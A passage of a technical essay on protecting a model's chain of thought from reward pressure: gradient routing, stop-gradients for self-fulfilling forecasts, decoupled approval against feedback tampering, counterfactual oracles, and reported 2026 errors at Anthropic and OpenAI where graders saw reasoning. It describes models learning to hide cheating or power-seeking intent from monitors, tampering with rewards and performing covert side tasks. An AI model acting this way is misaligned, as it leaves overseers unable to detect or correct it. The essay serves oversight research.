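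The second copy doesn't have to be complete. The designer can keep the original weights frozen for both purposes and train a small set of added matrices, as in LoRA. This needs little extra memory. The program switches the matrices on only while the model produces the answer. They must stay off at the text's positions, even when the program reprocesses the text later. Otherwise, the answer will depend on hidden states that the frozen model never produced.

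Whether a frozen model's states are good enough for the answer depends on the task. In one experiment by Wu and colleagues, a new model learned to predict text while taking all its information about earlier positions from a frozen one. It reached a loss of 3.26, slightly better than the 3.28 from ordinary training. But the frozen model had already trained on the same task with the backward gradients in place, so its states were well suited to it. By contrast, the frozen backbone's states in the robot experiments weren't suited to movement.

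### Gradient routing

Gradient routing keeps one network but confines the updates from chosen data to chosen weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) define it in *Gradient Routing* by attaching a number α to each arrow of the computation graph for each training example. The backward pass multiplies the gradient along each arrow by that arrow's α. An α of 0 blocks the gradient, and if every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. The forward pass doesn't change.

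Their code does this with a detach. For a layer's output *h* and a mask *m*, the next layer receives

*m* × *h* + (1 − *m*) × SG{*h*}

The two parts always add up to *h*, but only the first carries a gradient. Suppose a layer outputs (5, 7), the mask is (1, 0) and the gradient arriving from above is (2, 3). The next layer still receives (5, 7), but the gradient passed down is (2, 0). That example therefore updates only the weights that produce the first number. A different example can use the mask (0, 1).

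Confining the answer's updates to certain weights protects the text only if those weights aren't used to produce it. In the two-weight example, routing the reward to φ alone leaves the probability of "sure" at 0.5, because its logit is θ. If the logit for "sure" were also θ + φ, the same routing would raise φ to 0.25 and the probability of "sure" to 0.562. To prevent this, the program would have to set φ to 0 whenever the model writes text.

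Attention creates another problem if the program masks gradients by position. Suppose the masks allow gradients to reach only the text's weights at text positions and only the answer's weights at answer positions. A gradient from the answer's loss can still reach the text's weights by traveling back through attention to a text position. To prevent this, the program can detach the keys and values at text positions, or run a separate backward pass for the answer's loss and discard every gradient on the text's weights.

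### What the 2024 experiments showed

Cloud and colleagues developed the method to control where a network stores particular knowledge or behaviour, and didn't test whether it could protect a model's words from a task reward. Their clearest result came from a small network that compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Training on the digits 0–4 could change only one half of these numbers, and training on 5–9 only the other half. A decoder trained on the half for 5–9 reconstructed those digits but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The split also needed a penalty on large values in the 32 numbers.

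Cloud and colleagues routed the single token "California" to one number in the hidden state of a language model with 303 million weights. Afterwards, that number was also strongly associated with words they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They call this absorption. Once a region has learned something from the routed examples, it also helps with similar examples, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

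They then tried to confine knowledge of viruses to a small part of a 700-million-weight model by routing 20 related words. Deleting that part raised the loss on virology text by 1.69 and on ordinary web text by 1.94. After brief retraining on ordinary text and then on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on web text. The virology knowledge was therefore harder to recover than general ability, but retraining on only two examples is a weak attempt to recover it.

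The experiment closest to the case of text and reward used a policy gradient. It trained an agent on a 5 × 5 grid, where the agent could reach a diamond or a ghost. The agent's network blended the outputs of two sub-networks, called experts. When the training program could check which square the agent had reached, the reward trained only the matching expert. Otherwise the reward trained the whole network. After training, the researchers steered the agent with the diamond expert. When the program could check only 5% of the target squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods that could check six times as many. Cloud and colleagues describe the setting as simplistic, and their method requires that the network still behave sensibly with one expert turned off.

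Routing also made the models worse at the material they were meant to keep, and the results depended on careful choices of what to route and where. Another design gave labelled examples their own expert, separate from the ordinary one, and never used both experts on the same example. It failed when some labels were missing, because unlabelled examples trained the ordinary expert. Missing labels wouldn't be a problem for protecting text, since the program always knows which tokens are text and which are the answer. But the design separated only some layers and left attention shared, so it would need further changes to keep an answer's reward from affecting the text.

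### Later versions

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when a mask is applied to a layer's output, examples that should train only their own region can still change weights elsewhere. This happens because the mask, like any detach, does not prevent updates to the weights that come after it.

Their version computes all the gradients normally, then sets those of the protected weights to zero. This closes the gap and disturbs the rest of training less, since gradients can still pass through the protected layers to the permitted weights. The program switches off the special region in the forward pass for examples of the material to keep, so that the rest of the network learns to work without that region. A designer who needs an exact guarantee also has to prevent momentum and weight decay from moving weights whose gradient is zero.

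Shilov and colleagues tested this on a 64-million-weight model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish routed to a small region. They deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the region, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage was smaller in larger models, though the largest model compared had only 64 million weights. In a second test, a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia needed about 5–6% more computation to reach the same performance on general topics. All of these models are far smaller than commercial ones.

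*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies similar masks to mixture-of-experts models, in which a small component called a router picks a few experts for each token. Hazardous text trains only a designated group of experts, ordinary text trains only the original ones, and the router can't choose the designated group for ordinary text. While the experts train, attention and the other shared weights stay frozen.

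The same layout could help protect the text, with one group of experts for the text and another for the answer, but both kinds of data would still train the router. A reward on the answer could therefore change which of the text's experts the router picks, and so change the words. Removing this last influence requires freezing the part of the router that chooses among the text's experts, or giving the text its own router.

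## Influence that returns through data, people and selection

A model's words can also affect training by routes outside the network, its optimiser and the program that scores it. People act on the words, an agent follows them to a new place, or a developer saves them to train the next model. Each of these can change the training data or the choice of model. None of them appears in the computation graph, so a zero gradient doesn't rule them out.

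### A forecast that changes the event

The simplest case is a published forecast. If a newspaper's AI system predicts a run on a bank, some readers will withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. *Performative Prediction* (2020) sets out a general theory of models that change the data they are supposed to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to forecasters that state probabilities.

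A function *f* describes the forecaster's influence. When the forecaster publishes the forecast *p*, the event happens with probability *f*(*p*). Suppose *f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.2*p*, so the event has a 30% chance after a forecast of 0 and a 50% chance after a forecast of 1. A forecast is a *fixed point* if *f*(*p*) = *p*, so it is still accurate after people react to it. The only fixed point in this example is 0.375.

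A scoring rule grades the forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is *proper* if, for an event with a fixed probability *q*, no forecast has a better expected score than *q* itself. It is *strictly proper* if every other forecast does worse. Squared error is strictly proper. The loss is (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and its expected value is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

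The term (*p* − *q*)² measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and *q*(1 − *q*) measures how unpredictable the event is. If the forecaster can't affect *q*, it can reduce only the inaccuracy, so it minimizes its loss by forecasting honestly. If *q* depends on the forecast, so that *q* = *f*(*p*), the forecaster can also lower its loss by making the event more predictable.

In the example, the expected loss is 0.6*p*² − 0.4*p* + 0.3, which is lowest at *p* = 0.333. The event then has a 36.7% chance, so the forecast is too low by 0.033. This inaccuracy adds about 0.001 to the loss, but the low forecast also pushes the event's chance further from 50%, which lowers the loss by about 0.002 compared with the honest forecast.

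| What the forecaster optimises | Forecast | True chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full score, including its effect on the event | 0.333 | 0.367 | 0.2333 |
| Accuracy only, with a stop-gradient before the event | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.2344 |

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error, has cases like this, even when there is only one fixed point. They also prove that if *f* is a random smooth function, under fairly mild conditions the best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random influence functions, the average distance between the best forecast and the true probabilities was 0.100.

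A better scoring rule helps only partly. With two outcomes, some proper rules bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the designer likes, but they penalize the same error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, which would make them hard to use in training. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

### What the stop-gradient removes

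In a companion post, Treutlein and Hudson leave the scoring rule alone and put a stop-gradient in front of the world's response. For squared error, the gradient of the full expected loss has two parts:

2(*p* − *f*(*p*)) + *f*′(*p*)(1 − 2*p*)

Here *f*′ is the slope of *f*. The left part pulls the forecast towards the true chance, and the right part comes from the forecast's effect on the event. Detaching *f*(*p*) removes the right part. At a forecast of 0.375, the left part is 0 and the right part is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Gradient descent on the full loss therefore moves the forecast down from 0.375, while descent with the stop-gradient leaves it there.

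Two definitions from the theory of performative prediction describe the difference. Let *S*(*p*, *q*) be the expected score of forecast *p* when the event has probability *q*. A forecast *p*\* is *performatively optimal* if *p* = *p*\* maximises *S*(*p*, *f*(*p*)), which scores each forecast using the probability that forecast would produce. It is *performatively stable* if *p* = *p*\* maximises *S*(*p*, *f*(*p*\*)), which scores every forecast using the probability that *p*\* produces. In the example, 0.333 is optimal and 0.375 is stable.

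Treutlein and Hudson prove that under a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points:

- Suppose *p*\* is a fixed point. The event then has probability *p*\*, and because the rule is proper, no forecast scores better than *p*\*. So *p*\* is stable.
- Suppose *p*\* is stable. It then has the best score when the event's probability is *f*(*p*\*). Under a strictly proper rule, only the forecast *f*(*p*\*) has the best score at that probability, so *p*\* = *f*(*p*\*).

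The stop-gradient therefore makes the forecaster accurate by making its forecasts self-fulfilling.

An ordinary training loop already contains this stop-gradient, even if nobody wrote `detach`. The program publishes a forecast, waits, records the outcome as 0 or 1, and differentiates the squared error with the recorded outcome as a constant. If the forecast is 0.5, the event happens 40% of the time, so the average gradient is 2 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.2 and training lowers the forecast towards 0.375.

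Whether training reaches a fixed point depends on how strongly the world reacts to the forecasts. If the developer fully retrains the forecaster on the outcomes of each forecast, its forecast goes from 0.5 to 0.4, then 0.38, then 0.376. *Performative Prediction* proves that such retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't react too strongly to the model, and that it can fail to converge if any of these conditions doesn't hold. Suppose a traffic forecast sends drivers to other roads, so that *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*. A forecast of 0.2 leads to a jam 80% of the time, so retraining raises the forecast to 0.8, and jams then occur 20% of the time. The forecast alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. Small gradient steps would bring it to 0.5, which is accurate.

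### The starting point decides which forecast comes true

Suppose a bank run has a 5% chance if the published forecast is below 0.5 and a 95% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.95 are then both fixed points. If each training step halves the gap between the forecast and the true chance, a forecaster that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.225, then 0.138, and ends at 0.05. One that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.775, then 0.863, and ends at 0.95. Both end up accurate, with the same expected loss of 0.0475, but the bank almost certainly survives in the first case and fails in the second.

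Oesterheld and colleagues give a smoother version of the bank run with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Treutlein and Hudson prove that, under some smoothness conditions, small steps converge to a nearby fixed point if the slope of *f* there is below 1. The slope at 0.6 is about 1.2, so a forecaster that starts slightly below 0.6 drifts down to 0.1, and one that starts slightly above it drifts up to 0.9.

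Treutlein and Hudson still prefer a forecaster with a stop-gradient to one without, for two reasons. The stop-gradient forecaster reports what it believes, which gives people better information for their decisions and lets designers look for situations with a single, safe fixed point. It also doesn't optimise its choice among fixed points.

Changing the bank example slightly shows why the choice matters. If the chance of a run after a low forecast is 20% instead of 5%, the honest forecasts are 0.2 and 0.95, with expected losses of 0.16 and 0.0475. A forecaster that optimises its full score will publish 0.95 and probably cause a run, because a nearly certain run is easier to predict than one with a 20% chance. With the stop-gradient, a forecaster that starts at 0.4 settles at 0.2.

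They also warn that a forecaster with a stop-gradient may influence outcomes while finding a fixed point, possibly with bad consequences. They consider it safest to ask only about things the forecast can't influence. Even if training sets the right incentives, a model may pursue a different objective on new questions. An accurate forecast also isn't necessarily good for the people who receive it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape events while their forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, and questions whether such forecasts are valuable.

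### Rewards that bring the incentive back

As with any detached value, the loss still depends on how the forecast affects the world, so a method that learns from the value of the loss can restore the incentive to influence the world.

A policy gradient can reinforce a forecast for its effect on readers, even though no gradient passes through them. In the changed bank example, suppose a model samples "20%" or "95%" with equal probability and receives minus the squared error as its reward. The average rewards are −0.16 and −0.0475 respectively, so the gradient on the logit for "95%" is 0.25 × 0.1125 = 0.028. Training therefore makes "95%", the forecast that causes the run, more common. Treutlein and Hudson note that Q-learning has the same effect, because it estimates the average score of each possible forecast and then favours the one with the highest.

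A developer could introduce this incentive by accident. A language model usually states its forecasts in sampled words, so switching from training on recorded outcomes to rewarding the model's own forecasts changes what it optimises, even if the scoring rule stays the same.

### Selecting models by their results

Choosing between trained models can also reward influence over outcomes, even when training did not. Suppose a team trains two forecasters for the changed bank example, both with the stop-gradient, from starting points of 0.4 and 0.6. They settle at 0.2 and 0.95, and both are accurate. If the team deploys the one with the lower squared error, it will choose the one at 0.95, which causes bank runs.

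Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020) using population-based training, which trains many models in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the weights and training settings of the worst 20% with copies from the best 20%, then randomly changes those settings. The program never differentiates through a model's effects on its surroundings, but the ranking can depend on those effects.

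"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" describes small environments in which a model can improve its future results by changing its own data. In one, the model predicts two random numbers whose averages are both 0. Predicting more than 0.5 for one number raises the expected squared error on that number from 1 to at least 1.25, but removes the randomness from the other number at the next step. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent predicted values near 0, as intended. With population-based training and large populations, models often learned to make the wrong prediction because it made the other number easier to predict later.

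In another environment, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 points in the current round and raises it by 1 point in the next. The agent was trained only on the current reward, so it should have learned to defect. It did so when trained with a policy gradient alone, because the benefit of cooperating arrived after the reward for that move. Adding population-based training often led the agent to cooperate.

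Selecting after every round didn't prevent this. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its current reward tends to be higher, and selection favours it. Even without a population, Q-learning failed for a similar reason. In three of five runs, its agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender trained to predict which article a user would click. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. At the same accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. The simulation was designed so that some change was inevitable,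 and it doesn't measure how much real recommenders change their users.

One proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each model to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of its influence goes to another model. In the small environments, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level of ordinary training, except in some small populations with very frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in the recommender.

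A developer who relies on a stop-gradient therefore has to examine how the team chooses settings, checkpoints and finished models. One safeguard is to compare the candidates on a fixed set of past events that none of them could have influenced. In the bank example, comparing forecasts with observed frequencies also avoids the problem, because both forecasters match those frequencies exactly and neither gains an advantage by causing a run.

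### Text that trains later models

A reward can also influence a later model through text that an earlier model wrote. In the two-weight example of the previous section, rewarding the answer raised the share of texts containing the word "sure" from 50% to 75%, although the reward never depended on that word. If a developer saves those texts and trains a new model to imitate them, the new model will also write "sure" 75% of the time. A gradient test on the new model would find no path from the reward, because the reward's effect is already in the target text.

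Filtering the saved texts creates another route for reward to influence the model's words. The earlier model wrote "work it out" half the time, and its answers were right 90% of the time after "work it out" and 50% of the time after "guess". If the developer keeps only the episodes with correct answers, "work it out" makes up 0.45/0.70, or 64%, of the remaining texts. After a second round of imitation and filtering, it makes up 76%. Imitating the filtered texts therefore trains the model's words towards higher reward, even though the program never multiplies a reward by a log-probability.

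In its review, Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, so later models may inherit reasoning that is harder to monitor. Redwood calls this concern moderate and does not measure how much later models inherit. A commenter on the review suggests that imitation could also teach a model to write presentable reasoning even when the earlier model's reasoning was sound, but is unsure how much this matters in practice.

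Saying that a single training run protected a model's text is therefore a narrower claim than saying that the model's text is protected. To support the broader claim, the developer needs a record of where the training text came from, which rewards shaped the models that wrote it, and how the developer chose what to keep.

### Language that steers what an agent sees

Language can influence what a core learns by changing the data it trains on. If a language part's output directs a robot to look at the red cube, the robot collects more images of red cubes, which then train its perception. No language gradient enters the core, so the system can still satisfy Fang's rule of write protection.

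Fang calls this route the environment loop and tried to measure it in a 7 × 7 grid. In one condition, guidance led the agent through a systematic scan of the grid, and in the other the agent explored at random. Across 15 pairs of runs, the guided agent predicted the results of its actions 1.2 percentage points more accurately on average, and it did better in 11 pairs. The difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.277, 95% confidence interval about −1.1 to 3.5 points).

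The paper's summary of the experiments conflicts with these figures, listing 10 runs and a difference of 1.8 points (*p* ≈ 0.108). Neither set establishes an effect. They don't show that the route is harmless either, because both agents had covered nearly the whole grid after 500 steps and so had similar experiences. Fang describes the mechanism as plausible but empirically weak, and suggests comparing an agent that acts with one that only observes.

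The size of the effect should depend on how much of the environment the agent leaves unexplored. An agent that sees only a small part of a large world will learn mostly about the places language sends it to. If a language loss trains the part that gives the directions, that loss can change the core's weights through the data. To detect this in the comparison of two training runs described earlier, each copy has to collect its own data, because replaying the same recorded data to both would hide the difference.

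### Scoring one action and taking another

A designer can also cut the outer loop, so that the effects of a model's output don't determine how training scores that output. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) does this for agents that could interfere with their own feedback. One of its examples is a personal assistant that learns to make its user easier to satisfy.

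In this method, a supervisor gives each action an approval score that accounts for its long-term consequences. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from the same probabilities. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, called the query. Training then changes the probability of the query only.

For example, suppose an agent works half the time and tampers half the time. Working has an approval of 1 and tampering has an approval of 0, but tampering also adds 10 to whatever score the program records at that step. If the agent receives a score for the action it takes, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10. The gradient on the logit for tampering is then 0.25 × (10 − 1) = 2.25, so training makes tampering more common.

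With independent sampling, the extra 10 arrives half the time, whichever action the agent asks about. A query about working scores 1 + 5 = 6 on average, and one about tampering scores 0 + 5 = 5. The gradient is 0.25 × (5 − 6) = −0.25, the same as if tampering had no effect on the scores. The bonus doesn't depend on the query, so it cancels, as the politeness bonus did earlier.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The program stored the feedback given to the agent as the distance between two blocks that the agent could move.

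| Training method | Episodes with tampering (%) | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84 | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18 | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independent query | 6 | 13.7 |
| True reward, stored out of the agent's reach | 6 | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from scoring each action by approval instead of optimising later rewards. Sampling the query independently lowered the rate from 18% to 6%, which matches the rate for an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. Most of these figures are averages over only two training runs. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well human supervisors would do. People may find it harder to judge an action when they can't see its results.

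The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, because some actions increase approval specifically for themselves. A flattering answer might persuade a user that flattery is helpful. In the example, if tampering added 10 only to queries about tampering, those queries would score 5 on average and the gradient would again favour tampering. But if the agent tampered only 1% of the time, they would score 0.1 on average, less than the 1 for working, and training would still discourage tampering. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can still work if such actions stay rare, but they do not prove this.

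Treutlein and Hudson point out that the same technique can implement the stop-gradient for a forecaster when the score isn't differentiable. The model samples one forecast to publish and independently samples another to score against the outcome. In the changed bank example, with both forecasts equally likely, the average chance of a run is 57.5%. At that average, "20%" and "95%" both have an expected loss of 0.385, so the push towards "95%" disappears. If the model already publishes one of them more often, training favours that one, so the model's starting probabilities still determine which forecast it learns to publish.

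### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a design that also removes self-fulfilling forecasts. An oracle here is an AI system that can only answer questions. In their counterfactual oracle, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. Otherwise, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

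The reward is *I* × *S*, where *S* is a proper score and *I* is 1 if the system hid the answer and 0 if it didn't. Readers cannot change this reward as long as nobody can manipulate the automatic scoring. The best answer is the expected outcome if nobody reads it.

The experiment used 26 fictional companies. When people read the oracle's prediction for a company, its profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have earned 6, the oracle learns to predict 6, but publishing this raises the profit to 7.8. As training continued, the oracle's error went to zero for hidden predictions and stayed above zero for published ones. A forecaster with a stop-gradient would settle at 10.5, which is accurate because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate when its predictions are published, but it has no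 incentive to influence the result.

For warnings, a prediction of what will happen if nobody acts is often the more useful answer. A city that asks about flood damage wants this prediction so that it can prevent the damage. But the system must be able to check the outcome without using the answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle is rewarded for answering well only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden.

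They also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the system hides the first answer. The first oracle might predict that people will read the second oracle's answer, which would bring back the influence that the design removes.

The oracle also learns only from hidden answers, so if the system hides 1% of them, it gets about one training example per 100 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only in the world model the system uses for planning. The system then doesn't need to withhold answers from real users, but the oracle's accuracy depends on how well that model represents a world in which nobody reads the answers.

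## Checking what the grader reads: the errors found at OpenAI and Anthropic

The counterfactual oracle depends on a system that reliably hides some of its answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both failed at what seems like an easier task, hiding a model's reasoning from its grader. In 2026, each company disclosed that graders had accidentally received the chain of thought during the reinforcement learning of models it later released.

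OpenAI had already given a reason to keep graders from seeing a model's reasoning. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the company's researchers warn that training a model not to think about cheating doesn't remove all the cheating and can teach the model to hide its intent. A grader that sees the reasoning can have this effect even if nobody planned it. Suppose two episodes end with the same program, which passes its tests only because it contains the expected outputs, and in one of them the model wrote beforehand that it would copy those outputs in. A grader that sees only the program gives both episodes a reward of 1. A grader that also sees the reasoning may give 0 to the episode with the admission. The policy gradient then makes the admission rarer, but the model still gets full reward for copying the outputs when it doesn't admit to it.

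### Anthropic: 8% of episodes in three models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of customers in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model reports that a technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected the training of the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

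The 8% is the share of episodes in which the reward code received the model's reasoning, but the reasoning may have changed the reward in far fewer. A script that checks whether a spreadsheet cell holds the right number will return the same reward whatever reasoning it receives. In some cases, though, the reward code included preference models, which learn to score responses the way people would and whose scores can depend on anything in their input.

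Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden side task unnoticed, the success rate on transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic interprets this as a modest but notable improvement in controlling what the chain of thought contains. Mythos Preview is also generally much more capable than its predecessors, so the rise can't be attributed to the exposed episodes.

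An earlier, separate error had exposed reasoning in the training of Opus 4.6. In its post on Anthropic's errors, Redwood Research says this one affected less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. It adds that Claude Opus 4 had its reasoning exposed too, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood argues that the first error in Opus 4.6 should have led Anthropic to rework its process. It speculates that many teams were building training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

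Redwood also points out that Anthropic's safety case doesn't rely heavily on readable reasoning, so Redwood doesn't treat the errors as typical of the company's safety work. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text gives a complete and accurate picture of how the model reasons. The company judges that the errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes pose no significant safety risk at this level of capability, but that more capable models would require greater rigour.

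### OpenAI: a scan of past training runs

Redwood's post on Anthropic praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this kind of pressure, partly because the models seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave. OpenAI then built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought, ran it on earlier training runs, and found that some of its graders had been reading the reasoning as well. The models' candor was therefore poor evidence that the graders couldn't see the reasoning.

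The error affected several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. According to Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's findings, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete records of a training episode) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability, meaning how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning and watching its actions.

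OpenAI offered two lines of evidence. First, it compared scores from a grader that saw the reasoning with scores from one that didn't, and found that they agreed about as often as scores from two blind graders with slightly different instructions. Second, its numerical measure of the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the same score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

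### What could escape that evidence

Redwood accepts that these results rule out a large, easily measured effect, which had been a real possibility, but a weak or rare effect is harder to exclude.

The grader comparison can't detect an effect smaller than the ordinary disagreement between graders. If two blind graders disagree 3% of the time because of the wording of their instructions, the comparison wouldn't reveal a further 1% caused by the reasoning. The monitorability score could miss a model that stops mentioning one rare but important thing while the rest of its reasoning stays as readable as before.

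Redwood describes a case that fits all the published evidence. In 0.1% of the affected trajectories, the model mentions in its reasoning that it wants power for itself. The grader lowers the reward only in those trajectories, and the model learns not to mention the goal. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. They may have read enough trajectories to know that no such mentions occurred.

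The case involves a tiny share of the training data. The review multiplies 1.5% by 0.1% and gets 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, but the product is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or one trajectory in about 67,000. The larger figure is correct for the review's other calculation, which assumes that the reasoning affects 1% of the grader's scores. In that calculation, the reviewer supposes that the whole run might have covered ten trillion tokens, so up to 1.5 billion of them would have been under training pressure. Redwood thinks it plausible that even this small share amounts to more training than almost any published experiment has used to study how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability.

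A model with a single logit illustrates how rarity and scale trade off. Suppose it mentions the goal in 0.1% of episodes and loses a reward of 1 whenever the affected grader sees the mention. If that grader scored every episode, the average gradient on the logit would be about −0.001. If it scored only 1.5% of episodes, the gradient would be about −0.000015, and halving the rate of mentions would take about 67,000 steps of size 1. A rare admission is therefore slow to train away, which counts somewhat against Redwood's scenario. But real models share weights across prompts, so similar admissions can disappear together, and the number of updates in a commercial run is confidential.

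OpenAI tried to answer the question of scale with experiments that put pressure on the chain of thought and checked whether properties of the reasoning changed, such as how confident it sounded. All but one of them applied the pressure to more samples than any of the affected released models had received. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI studied, but doubts that the result carries over to rare mentions of bad goals, which might respond to training at a very different speed. It asks OpenAI to repeat the experiments with those mentions as the target.

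The reviewer estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that news of the error would otherwise have caused. This figure is a share of the reviewer's own concern, not an 80% chance that no harm occurred. Separately, the reviewer gives a tentative 3% chance that the training made the models stop mentioning power-seeking goals or other alarming things.

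Even then, the reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do damage, because planning the attempt would take some thought. But developers would have lost the stray remarks that reveal a model has the wrong goals. Redwood adds that those goals could then lead to subtle misbehaviour, or pass to later models that learn from the model's outputs.

Redwood finds OpenAI's analysis very reasonable if the undisclosed details are as harmless as the company suggests, but "absolutely not convincing" if it assumes that OpenAI chose what to publish in order to reassure people. OpenAI did add answers to the reviewer's most important questions after seeing a draft of the review.

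### Change the reasoning and keep the rest

In its post on Anthropic, Redwood Research suggests testing the grader directly. The tester changes only the chain of thought in a finished episode, leaving the answer and tool calls fixed, and computes the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the chain of thought is affecting it.

A useful test applies several changes to each episode:

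- delete the reasoning
- replace it with reasoning from an unrelated episode
- add a sentence that praises the answer
- add an admission of cheating or of a hidden goal

The last change deals with the rare effect in Redwood's scenario. If a grader reacts only to admissions, and these occur in 0.1% of episodes, swapping ordinary reasoning among 1,000 episodes will involve about one admission. Writing an admission into all 1,000 would lower the score every time. However, this method can only test content that somebody has already thought of.

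Language-model graders often give different scores to the same episode, so the tester needs repeated scores. Suppose a grader's scores on a ten-point scale vary with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between one score with the original reasoning and one with the changed reasoning then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. Averaging *n* such differences reduces the standard deviation to √(2/*n*), which is 0.05 for 800 pairs. An average shift of 0.1 points, or two standard deviations, is then just large enough to distinguish from noise.

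Redwood also considers a grader that mostly ignores the reasoning but shifts its score by one point in 1% of cases. If all the shifts go in the same direction, the average moves by 0.01 points, and the tester needs 80,000 pairs to detect this equally clearly. If they go in both directions, the average may not move, so the tester also has to compare the spread of the differences with the spread from scoring the unchanged episode twice.

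Comparing the grader's inputs instead of its rewards avoids the noise. The tester builds the complete input twice, once with each version of the reasoning, and checks that the two match character for character. If they do, the change in reasoning cannot affect the reward, however sensitive the grader is. An unchanged reward is weaker evidence, because the grader may have received the reasoning without it affecting the score in that test. The earlier gradient tests drew a similar distinction between a zero gradient and an absent one.

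Reward code needs a slightly different check, because it often receives the whole episode as one object and picks out the parts it uses. The tester can remove the reasoning from that object before scoring. If the code then fails or returns a different reward, it depends on the reasoning. Otherwise, the designer can leave the reasoning out permanently.

The test should also cover any steps between the grader and the loss. For instance, a penalty on episode length may count the reasoning tokens even when the grader receives only the answer. To catch this, the tester compares the final number that multiplies the log-probabilities, holding the other attempts in the group fixed.

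Passing the test shows that the reasoning doesn't directly affect the reward. The test holds the answer fixed, so it deliberately excludes reasoning's effect on reward through a better answer. It also can't detect effects through shared weights, or reasoning that the model repeats in its answer, where the grader is supposed to read it.

### How many inputs to read

The simplest check is to print the grader's input and read it. Redwood estimates that reading 100 random inputs would probably have caught the error that affected 8% of episodes, as long as the reader knew that the inputs shouldn't contain the reasoning.

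The arithmetic is simple. If a share *f* of episodes is faulty, a random episode is clean with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent ones are all clean with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one faulty input is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

For 8% and 100 inputs, this is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%. The table applies the formula to the three errors, assuming the reader recognises the reasoning whenever it appears.

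| Error | Share of episodes | Chance of catching it with 100 inputs | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
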